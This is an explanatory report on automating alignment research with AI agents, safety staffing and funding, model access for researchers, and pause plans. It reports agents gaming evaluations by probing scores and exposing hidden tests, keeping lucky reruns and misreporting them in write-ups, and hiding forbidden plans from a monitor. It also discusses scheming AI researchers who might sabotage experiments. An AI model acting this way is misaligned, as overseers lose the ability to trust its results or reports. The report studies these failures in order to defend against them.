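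The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score each time, so an agent would change its answer to a single question and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was severe, at about ten in hundreds of hours of work. On coding questions, agents ran programs they were supposed to judge without running. Wen and colleagues patched the environment, and the agents found new tricks. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

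Chen and colleagues applied the approach to ten known alignment failures, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small model. Training was limited to about 30 minutes on one chip per method, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general ability. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

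The team compared the agents with 28 people who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' score was the highest of about 150 noisy ones. The agents did equally well whether they started from a human idea or chose their own, which is more relevant to a surge. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, had described proposing research directions as the only meaningful role left to people in the weak-to-strong study. Even that role may be shrinking on problems with good benchmarks.

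The check on general ability used only 200 to 300 questions per test, so it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The methods chosen for all ten failures passed, even though they all made models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Using ten times as many questions would have allowed the check to detect drops of about four points, and would be an easy way to use extra chips.

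In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. This is close to what a company would want from its AI researchers in a pause. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, gave the model an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the score came from Petri, an automated audit, and Sonnet 5 had been choosing its data to do well on Petri, so the audit was not an independent check as it had been in the experiments on small models.

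These results cover only failures that someone has already described and learned to measure. The title of another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), makes this limit explicit. A failure that first appears in a more capable model has no benchmark. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Each trial would then take days instead of half an hour, and the automated researchers would test far fewer ideas.

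### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research tasks without a score. They gave the central question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who wrote the papers to review the results. One question, from researchers at Britain's AISI, was how a language model's personas are structured and how far anyone can control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data differs from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for chips.

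The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. The agents tested these on small or artificial datasets, got weak results, abandoned them and wrote papers about the failure. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed there, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers also rated the drafts. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

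More money would not have fixed this, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. During a surge, a company might assign a hundred agents to test a hundred alignment ideas and drop those with negative results. If those agents tested the ideas as poorly as these two did, the company would discard good ideas on evidence that looked thorough.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they had answered the same question themselves in their own way. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, had nearly all the same problems.

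AI agents may not succeed even when their work can be scored. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent human-invented technique, unknown to the agents, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

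GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch corrected for this. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, though its write-up reported a gain. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also presented borrowed or useless components as new. Epoch's staff had to check every claim themselves, which used up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

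Newer models that had probably learned the human method from their training data did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method without acknowledging its source, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Evidently, carrying out an idea well is difficult even when the idea is already known.

The agents in the weak-to-strong study had some advantages over Epoch's agents. They were compared with two people who had tuned old methods for a week, whereas Epoch's agents had to match successful published research. The weak-to-strong agents could also test an idea on small models in under two hours, get a score and try again.

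These findings may not stay true for long. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of Epoch's regular work, including planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and Astra met about 65% of the requirements. Eight months earlier, AI had failed every one of his own tasks that a colleague tried to give it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Models have since helped prove theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove, so a lack of good ideas can hardly be the whole problem. But agents working on mathematics can find out whether an idea worked, while an agent studying personas has to judge that for itself.

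### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a strategy on this difference in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He wants developers to aim first for AI that does alignment research safely and at least as well as the best human experts. Such an AI would be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and it would then help with the remaining work. People could keep supervising it, so reaching this point would not require a handoff.

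If the AI is not scheming, the main obstacle is that people have to recognise good research to train for it. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some work is judged by a number that should go up, as in the study of ten alignment failures. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in that people disagree about what an experiment means, but each interpretation makes predictions that further experiments can test. Conceptual research, such as a definition of agency, a new account of how AI might become dangerous or an overall strategy, cannot be tested this way, so people can only think about it and argue.

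His argument then runs as follows:

1. People have a good record of judging empirical science, so they can probably judge empirical alignment research by AI systems well enough to automate it.
2. People have a poor record of judging conceptual work. Philosophers, for example, still disagree about very old questions.
3. Automated empirical researchers could run enormous numbers of experiments on methods of judging. They could test debate and similar schemes, study how models' behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, and improve interpretability and the detection of scheming.
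4. Better methods of judging would make it possible to automate conceptual research too.

The third step matters because people can trust a piece of work by examining either the work itself or how it was produced. A reader who can't follow a physics textbook may still trust it because competent, honest physicists wrote it. People usually have good evidence that a human colleague is making an honest effort. They have much less evidence of this for an AI, and Carlsmith hopes that empirical research can provide it.

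He also expects commercial demand to help, because companies want AI that can design products and look for cancer treatments, and those tasks have the same problem of judging work without a simple score. But the help could come too late if AI learns to speed up capability research before anyone has solved the problem more generally.

The argument is weakest at the fourth step. Researchers can test a method of judging only on questions whose answers they know, but they would have to trust it on questions whose answers nobody knows. Carlsmith leaves open how far such methods will work beyond the questions used to test them. He thinks building the first trustworthy AI researchers will probably not require major conceptual advances, although reaching a safe superintelligence will. Anyone who doubts the first of these claims, as Soares presumably would, should expect a surge of AI labour to stall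 early.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* also casts doubt on the first step, because much empirical alignment research involves judgements that experiments can't settle. Researchers can't put a powerful model where it could cause a disaster and count how often it does, so they study stand-ins, such as deliberately misaligned models or tests of honesty. Someone then has to decide how much a result on the stand-in reveals about the real model. In physics, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but an alignment team whose safety assessment is too optimistic might learn of the mistake only after the company had released the model.

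For the same reason, AI may speed up capability research more than safety research. A capability team trains a model, runs a benchmark that measures roughly what the team wants, and adjusts the training. Safety research has no such benchmark for what matters most, which is one reason Greenblatt uses an exponent of 0.6 in his notes for the AI 2040 roadmap. Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to grade new attempts. A surge could pay those experts to produce examples and grades, but every other part of the surge would need the same people.

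### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Even AI systems that aren't scheming can produce misleading research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that their errors will be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training rewards AI systems for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly those the judges don't notice. Some are also errors no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested, and a reviewer checking the statistics may never look at the file names.

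Errors in AI research are also likely to resemble one another, since copies of a model share the same training. Suppose a company has ten studies of a new model, each with a 20% chance of missing a serious danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that the studies share a mistaken assumption that makes them all miss it, the chance is at least 5%, even with a thousand more studies that share the assumption. The company would need studies that rest on different assumptions, preferably from different models and from people.

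In the study of ten failures, the agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw its results, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. A later search found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Some agents had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the 39 methods became the team's chosen method for any failure. But the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed the same things they would miss. A company preparing for a surge could arrange in advance to use another company's model as the monitor.

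A scheming AI researcher would be worse than one that makes unintended errors, because it would choose its errors. It could weaken the most important experiment and do honest work elsewhere. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines a plan that uses each generation of agents to show that the next is safe. Under that plan, a single successful deception could carry over to later generations. Carlsmith sees three ways to deal with the risk: developers could use AI systems that lack the long-term goals scheming requires, detect and remove scheming, or use suspect systems only for work that people can check very thoroughly. He finds the last option frightening and would accept it only for a short time.

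Open cheating already makes agents' work hard to use. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR warned that its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted such attempts. A company would have the same difficulty working out how much alignment research its agents had really done.

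### A hundred reports a day

Suppose a company's agents write a hundred research reports a day and its staff can properly assess five. Even five may be optimistic, since Kirgis and colleagues report that an expert needed days to grade one agent-written paper. If each report took two days, assessing five a day would occupy ten experts full time, and assessing a hundred would require two hundred.

With ten times the chips, the agents could write a thousand reports a day, and the staff would still assess five. What the company gains depends on how it picks those five. Suppose that one report in ten is sound and useful, and that an AI reviewer screens the reports first and passes 80% of the good ones. The staff then pick five at random from those that pass, and on average they find this many good reports:

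| Screening | 100 reports a day | 1,000 reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Passes 10% of the bad reports | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Passes 1% of the bad reports | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The extra chips would do much more good here if agents used them to screen reports, because writing more reports would achieve nothing. Agents could repeat each experiment from scratch, try it on other models and look for the assumption most likely to fail, to keep weak reports from reaching a person.

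The company could also have the AI reviewer rank the reports, with staff reading only the top five each day. If the ranking tracks quality, more reports help, because the best five of a thousand should be better than the best five of a hundred. But suppose one report in 200 contains a mistake that impresses the ranker more than good work does. At a hundred reports a day, the staff would see one of these every other day, on average. At a thousand, they would see five a day, which would fill all five places. Adding chips would then have made the surge harmful, because the staff would be reading only the reports with the most persuasive mistakes.

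Reading a random sample avoids that problem and makes it harder for a scheming agent to predict which work people will examine. In a three-month pause of about 60 working days, the staff could assess 300 of 6,000 reports. If all 300 were sound, the staff could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the total, or some 60 reports, was flawed. That may be enough for routine tests of training methods, but it offers little protection if one flawed report could lead a company to release a dangerous model. It also covers only the flaws that a careful reader would notice.

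AI help can make staff faster at assessing reports, within limits. If agents can take over 30% of the work of an assessment, such as rerunning the code, staff get through seven reports a day instead of five. If agents can take over 80%, staff get through 25. Staff still have to judge whether the experiment bears on the real danger, which is the judgement that Carlsmith and the AISI researchers worry about most.

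Human review mostly doesn't limit work that has a trusted score, because people can check the test once and then use it to judge any number of methods. In the study of ten failures, the researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 answers for every benchmark they considered. With four to six benchmarks per failure, they inspected 2,000 to 3,000 items, and would have inspected the same number if the agents had tried 16,000 methods instead of 1,601. Reading each method's short paper for half an hour would have taken one person about 20 working weeks. For this kind of work, more chips produce more results until the agents have tried so many methods that some succeed by overfitting the tests. Progress then depends on how fast people can write and validate new tests.

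Before a surge, a company could test how well it screens open-ended research. The AI reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues noticed many of the flaws that human experts later raised, but listed them among dozens of minor points. Both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. To find out, a company could give them a few hundred finished papers of known quality, some with planted mistakes, and count how many good and flawed ones they let through.

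## Staff, grants and access to models

A company that uses AI systems to do research still needs human experts to assess their work. In 2025, only about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, and most of them already had projects. In a sudden surge, most of the added people would have to be newcomers or capability researchers freed by a pause.

### How many people there are

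The figure of 600 comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counts another 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. Its author had counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical people in 2022, so the technical field took three years to double. Some technical areas are tiny, with 11 people across the organisations listed under AI control and eight across those listed under agent foundations.

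The list's team sizes are estimates based on websites, LinkedIn profiles and publications. This method works badly for teams inside large companies, where the list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that each update had raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true current total might be 50–100% higher.

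In March, Olson (2026) made a rough count of safety staff for Bloomberg in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* puts her total at about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. A count six months earlier put OpenAI's number at 15. Hiring can't explain the difference, so the two counts must include different jobs. Content moderation, red-teaming and alignment research can all count as safety, and only some of the people doing this work could supervise an alignment project.

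### How much money there is

Philanthropic money is growing much faster than the field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, estimates what each large funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Manifund is a small funder, and many of the numbers are its best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Staff for AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|
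| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | 8 |
| Total | about 570 | about 1,850 | 140 |

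The total more than triples in a year, but it counts some money twice because funders also give to one another, and it includes policy work and training as well as research. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives Coefficient Giving's own figures as $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and over $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

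Many of these commitments cover several years. Redwood Research, for example, will get more than $70 million over two years. It had ten staff in the 2025 count, so the money would come to more than $3.5 million per person per year. Redwood will therefore have to hire quickly or spend heavily on compute.

Government money comes through separate programmes and is harder to add up. Britain's AISI had the largest technical team in the 2025 count, with 50 people. Its Alignment Project gets some of its money from companies and philanthropies. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on interpretability, control and related topics.

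Much larger sums may follow. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience". According to OpenAI's statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the foundation promised in March to invest at least $1 billion of this within 12 months. AI resilience includes defences against biological and cyber attacks, so alignment research will get only part of the money. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

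Anthropic's founders and staff also own shares they could give away. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models what would happen if the founders' shares and the OpenAI Foundation's stake both became easy to sell in 2028. Yearly funding for AI safety would jump from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field could use only $0.92 billion of that well. The field would catch up in 2033, after a backlog of about $20 billion built up.

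Chuzeville presents this as a scenario, not a forecast, and its spending capacity is an assumption. That capacity starts at $0.22 billion for 2025, less than Coefficient Giving alone committed that year. In 2026, funders expect to give twice the capacity Chuzeville assumes for 2028. Part of the gap exists because Chuzeville defines AI safety more narrowly than Manifund does. The rest of the gap means either that the field can absorb more than Chuzeville assumes or that funders are already giving it more than it can use well.

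### How a newcomer becomes productive

A newcomer with a technical background often starts with an introductory course and then applies for a fellowship. Each fellow has a mentor, an experienced researcher who suggests or approves a project, meets the fellow regularly and points out mistakes a beginner can't see. The first project takes about three months and ideally ends in a paper. The best fellows then continue for another six months or more before looking for a permanent job.

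The best-known of these programmes is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security). *MATS fellow selection* (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, and MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 places, or about one for every 18 applicants.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS's *Summer 2022* | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| MATS's *Summer 2025* | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
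| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

MATS has therefore grown mainly by adding mentors. At the 2026 ratio of fellows to mentors, doubling the number of fellows would require another 100 mentors from a field of perhaps a thousand people. In 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and MATS used 57, so willingness doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

The time needed to select and train people is a bigger problem for a surge. For the summer of 2026, MATS took applications from 16 December to 18 January, tested and interviewed candidates until March, and announced its decisions by early April. The fellowship ran from June to August. Someone who applied on the first day would have finished a first project about eight months later, and a three-month pause starting that day would have ended before the fellowship began.

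MATS could shorten this by keeping a reserve list. In 2026 it reviewed all applications centrally for the first time, so it could rank the strongest of the 2,080 people it turned down and call on them without starting a new round. These applicants would still need mentors. MATS is also moving to three cohorts a year. Its autumn programme lasts ten weeks and gives each fellow $5,000 a month for living costs and $8,000 a month for compute, according to MATS (2026).

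MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. At that rate, three cohorts of 120 would add about 270 people a year, a large number compared with the 600 in 2025. Some of them would have joined the field anyway, and the 75% doesn't measure the quality of their research. An alumni survey with 123 responses can't settle this either, because engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026).

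A funder can evidently pay a thousand people to start work within months, but no programme can provide mentors for that many people as quickly. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million in total, almost all of them in 2026.

### Capability researchers who change sides

A pause would free a much larger group of people already trained in machine learning. By Olson's figures, the four companies have about 28 other employees for every person in safety. Many of these employees work in sales, law or operations, but moving a tenth of all non-safety staff would almost quadruple the safety staff.

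Capability researchers could help with some alignment work in the first week. They know the company's code, can start a large training run and notice when it is going wrong, and have permission to use the newest models. They could build test environments, run the hundreds of training jobs in a model organism study, repeat earlier experiments on larger models, or speed up interpretability tools. Those who design reinforcement learning tasks know especially well how models cheat on them.

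Capability researchers' habits of judgement may carry over less well. A rising benchmark score is usually good news in their field, but in safety research a very good score can be a sign that the model has recognised the tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. People who have spent years improving scores will need time to learn to ask how a model might have produced a good result for a bad reason, and to learn which stand-ins for a scheming model have already proved misleading.

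Motivation could be a problem too. In *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, the LessWrong writer GradientDissenter worries that people who chose capability research may find safety work less interesting and do it less well, partly because it takes somewhat different skills. This is an impression, and nobody seems to have compared capability and safety researchers on the same safety task. Some staff might also leave for a competitor that had not paused, or spend a short pause preparing to resume their old project.

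Supervision would again limit how many people could be absorbed. Forty experienced safety researchers could supervise 48 people at MATS's 2026 ratio of participants to mentors, or about 177 at its 2022 ratio. Experienced engineers need less help than students, so a company might be able to supervise several hundred of them if it gave them clearly specified work, such as the 720 training runs in the earlier example.

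Before any pause, a company could lend a few dozen capability researchers to its safety teams for a month at a time to find out who adapts well to safety work. These researchers would already know the people and the tools when a surge came, and the safety teams would learn which tasks they could hand over.

### What very large budgets could buy

GradientDissenter has listed ways to spend enormous sums on AI safety once the better opportunities run out. The list is deliberately rough, and the author thought much better donations were available when writing it.

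| Item | What it could absorb |
|---|---|
| Rewards for AIs that report misaligned behaviour in themselves or others | Almost unlimited |
| Salaries high enough to attract AI company staff to safety | $7 billion a year |
| Compute for safety research | $100 million a year |
| Compute for AI agents that do safety research | Almost unlimited, once they can do it |
| Payments to AI companies for cheap safety measures | No estimate |
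| Public awareness | $500 million a year |
| Protective masks for everyone in the United States | $3 billion, once |
| Residence permits for 100 foreign researchers | $100 million, once |

Some of the largest items, such as masks to protect people from a pathogen that an AI had helped to design, would produce no alignment research. The $7 billion a year for salaries is nearly four times what all the funders in Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. It would pay 50 outstanding people $100 million each and about 200 junior people $10 million each. GradientDissenter calls this the most optimistic case, because the best people already have plenty of money and many are loyal to their employers. A shortage of managers would prevent hiring more junior people.

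GradientDissenter's estimate for compute, $100 million a year, is surprisingly low. Divided among the 600 technical researchers of 2025, it comes to about $14,000 a month each, less than twice what a MATS fellow gets. GradientDissenter reports that researchers outside the AI companies don't feel short of compute, while those inside say they benefit greatly from having a lot of it. GradientDissenter thinks this is probably because outsiders have not imagined what they could do with more, and also lack the software and the contracts with suppliers. Ambitions have since grown. In October 2026 Nvidia promised $250 million worth of compute over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year for one topic in one country, half of GradientDissenter's estimate for the whole field.

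The most outdated item on the list is GradientDissenter's claim that AI could not yet automate safety research. Agents can now do the part of that research whose results can be scored reliably. That part could absorb a great deal of money, as in Hobbhahn's proposal for $100 million grants.

Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, compared AI safety with other causes in a talk at The Curve, a 2025 conference. In the outline published by Manifund (2025), he put spending on AI at 100 to 1,000 times spending on safety, which he estimated at $100–500 million a year. Nonprofits spent about $10 billion a year on climate change, 20 to 100 times as much as on AI safety. Chen argued that the field lacked the financial mechanisms to grow to that size. He said that grants were slow and restrictive, and that funders waited for one another to commit first and paid what a project cost instead of what its results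 were worth.

### What stays scarce

More money does not automatically bring more people who can tell good projects from merely plausible ones. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, a new grantmaker can expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Recruiters have a reason to make a job sound important, but Coefficient Giving also names staff time as the main limit on what it can do. Even so, its careers page listed no open roles in mid-October 2026.

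Funders with too little time tend to back people they know and projects that other funders have already backed. Unusual ideas then go without money, while well-known researchers spend much of their time talking to donors. Coefficient Giving has responded by cutting steps from its process, so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster approval makes sense for people with a strong record, but with fewer checks, a poor project is more likely to be funded.

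Two other funders show the strain that larger sums can cause. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. The head of the organisation that runs the fund wrote that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Lightcone Commons, which relies on part-time evaluators, expected its first round to total $15–25 million, but it grew to about $45 million. Lightcone Commons had aimed to make recommendations around 23 October but had published no results by 1 November.

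Prizes need less judgement in advance than grants, because a grantmaker has to guess who will succeed, whereas a prize organiser describes a result and pays whoever achieves it. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft that could reach space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams spent more than $100 million on it before one won in 2004. DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a desert course, but none finished in 2004. DARPA doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished the next course in 2005.

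In both contests, everyone could see who had succeeded. The same is true of some alignment problems, including the one in ARC's contest for better estimators. An organiser could also hide an aim in a model and pay the first team to find it. But no organiser could confirm that a frontier model has no hidden aim, so this kind of prize can't be offered for the most important result. Prizes also take time and favour teams that can pay their own costs until they win. The X Prize ran for eight years, so a prize announced on the first day of a three-month pause would mostly reward work that was nearly finished.

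Funders can also pay for work already done or for taking a specific action. By the end of September 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI that accepts correction, had awarded $75,000 in prizes for existing work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a prize of $5–20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between frontier AI companies. If the prize worked, companies would agree on how outsiders may examine their security before a pause made such inspections urgent.

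### Has money or talent been the limit?

The balance between available funding and promising projects has shifted at least twice. For several years, funders said they had money left over after supporting every project they found promising. In 2022, FTX money drew more people into the field and then disappeared. By July 2023, according to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, funders had more good applications than they could fund.

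The post relied mostly on word of mouth, but several funders and research groups confirmed its claim in the comments. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants, wrote that it could use more funding. A representative of FAR, a research nonprofit, agreed, but would still rather hire a person who met its standard than have that person earn money elsewhere and donate it. One reader, however, had heard from staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that they lacked people to assess grants. Another pointed out that Open Philanthropy had raised its standard for grants after FTX collapsed, as a funder would if it were short of money.

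Large and small projects depended on different funders. In 2022 Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund's was $38,000. Assessing an established group takes about as much work as assessing an unknown individual, so a funder short of staff will prefer the group.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that there were "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". But some applicants still lack funding. That summer, a small programme called grantmaking.ai distributed $1 million and funded 33 of 581 applications, although its reviewers had endorsed 91.

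Readers of the 2023 post also argued about what would happen if alignment research had $100 billion a year. One expected more progress, since even a very inefficient system produces more than a few hundred hobbyists do. The reply was that people with nominally relevant but useless projects would soon make up over 90% of the field, and their idea of success would then determine who got the next grants. Cancer research still makes progress despite this problem because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, and alignment has no equivalent.

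The pessimist's argument is strong for agent foundations but weak for research on known failures that have good benchmarks, because a useless method would score poorly on them. The argument would apply fully to a government that wanted to spend billions within months, and less to a surge inside one company.

### Levels of access to models

A surge of money or people is of limited use to researchers who can't study the models that matter. Companies can grant several levels of access, and they don't always grant them in the same order.

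| Access | What it allows | Research that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Sending prompts and reading answers | Tests of cheating, red-teaming, debate between finished models |
| Fine-tuning interface | Training a private copy on one's own examples, within the company's rules | Simple model organisms, comparisons of some training methods |
| Full chain of thought | Reading the reasoning itself, where customers may see only a summary | Monitoring, studies of test awareness |
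| Activations | Recording and changing the model's internal state | Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering |
| Weights | Copying, altering and retraining the model freely | Verbalisers, thorough tests of training methods |
| Internal checkpoints and training environments | Comparing versions saved during training and repeating parts of it | Finding out where a bad behaviour came from |

For some research, a company can keep a model's weights on its own machines and let outsiders submit experiments. This gives researchers most of the scientific benefit of holding the weights, with less risk of theft, but someone has to build the service first. Models with public weights already give everyone the first five levels of access, but they lag behind the best closed models, and their makers rarely publish the checkpoints and environments.

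Theorists need almost no access to models. Researchers looking for the causes of bad behaviour are furthest from having the access they need, because their work depends on training data and checkpoints. An access agreement would help them more than a tenfold increase in budget.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Until 2026, outsiders mostly had to send AI companies questions to learn more than the public interface shows. An employee of METR writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that METR sent questionnaires to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for its Frontier Risk Report. Each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, so METR could ask whether a model reasoned in something other than text, but could not ask the company to describe in detail how it trained the model. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers.

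The companies could also redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the material. METR's first exercise inside a company involved a single employee, who spent three weeks hiding from his manager how it was going. When METR could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations that the small group had missed. This kind of secrecy makes a surge less effective because it keeps new people out and prevents those inside from asking for help.

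Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees have. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't block their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group agrees on a scope with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. During a three-month pause in training, a two-month delay could keep a result from other researchers until the company had resumed training, though the same delay would matter little in an ordinary year.

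These arrangements are for checking a company's safety, and they don't let outsiders run large alignment experiments of their own. They could still help a surge start faster, because the companies have now worked out contracts, accounts and redaction rules for a few outsiders. The companies could add terms to the contracts stating how many more people would get access if development paused. The four groups at OpenAI had about 94 technical staff in total in the 2025 count, so even if all of them had access, they would be only a small part of the field.

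### Research open to everyone

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly, would remove most of these barriers through what it calls total research transparency. Everyone could see whatever an AI company's researchers can see, such as training code or a new architecture, and could run any experiment those researchers can run, including fine-tuning. The weights would stay hidden from both the public and the researchers, and customers' data would remain private.

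The METR employee supports the idea in Planned Obsolescence for two reasons. Nobody knows in advance which details of training will matter for alignment, so outsiders need to be able to explore without justifying every question. Openness would also make rules easier to enforce, since researchers at competing companies would notice violations and have a strong incentive to report them. In a surge, openness would let hundreds of outside researchers start work on the real models and methods instead of substitutes.

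The obvious security objection is that training code and architectures would teach a rival how to build a model, even if the finished model's weights stayed locked. The METR employee accepts that the plan would wipe out extremely valuable company secrets and give up much of the American lead over China, and therefore expects a more limited system of outside auditors. Plan A assumes that China has agreed to open its research too. A company or country that opened its research alone during a pause might help a competitor overtake it, and the pause would be harder to maintain.

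Limited access carries a similar risk on a smaller scale. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking secrets in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with 40 people and about 63% with 1,000. Vetting lowers the risk per person but takes time, so a company could vet a few hundred outside researchers in advance. It could also let them work only on its own machines and give each project access only to the parts of the system it needs.

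## Published plans for a pause of months or of years

A company that vets outside researchers in advance still has to decide what they should work on when a pause begins. The published plans assume pauses of anywhere from a month to several decades, so the research they put first differs widely.

### A lead of one to twelve months

The alignment roadmap that accompanies AI 2040, by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, is meant for a company one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. They assume the company's managers would make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but would still lean towards carrying on. They call the roadmap "a very rough draft" and warn that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows it.

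Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, had already ranked such plans by how much support they get. He put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, which has the most support, and at 75% under Plan E, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. The roadmap is for Plan C. It has four phases:

| Phase | When it ends | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
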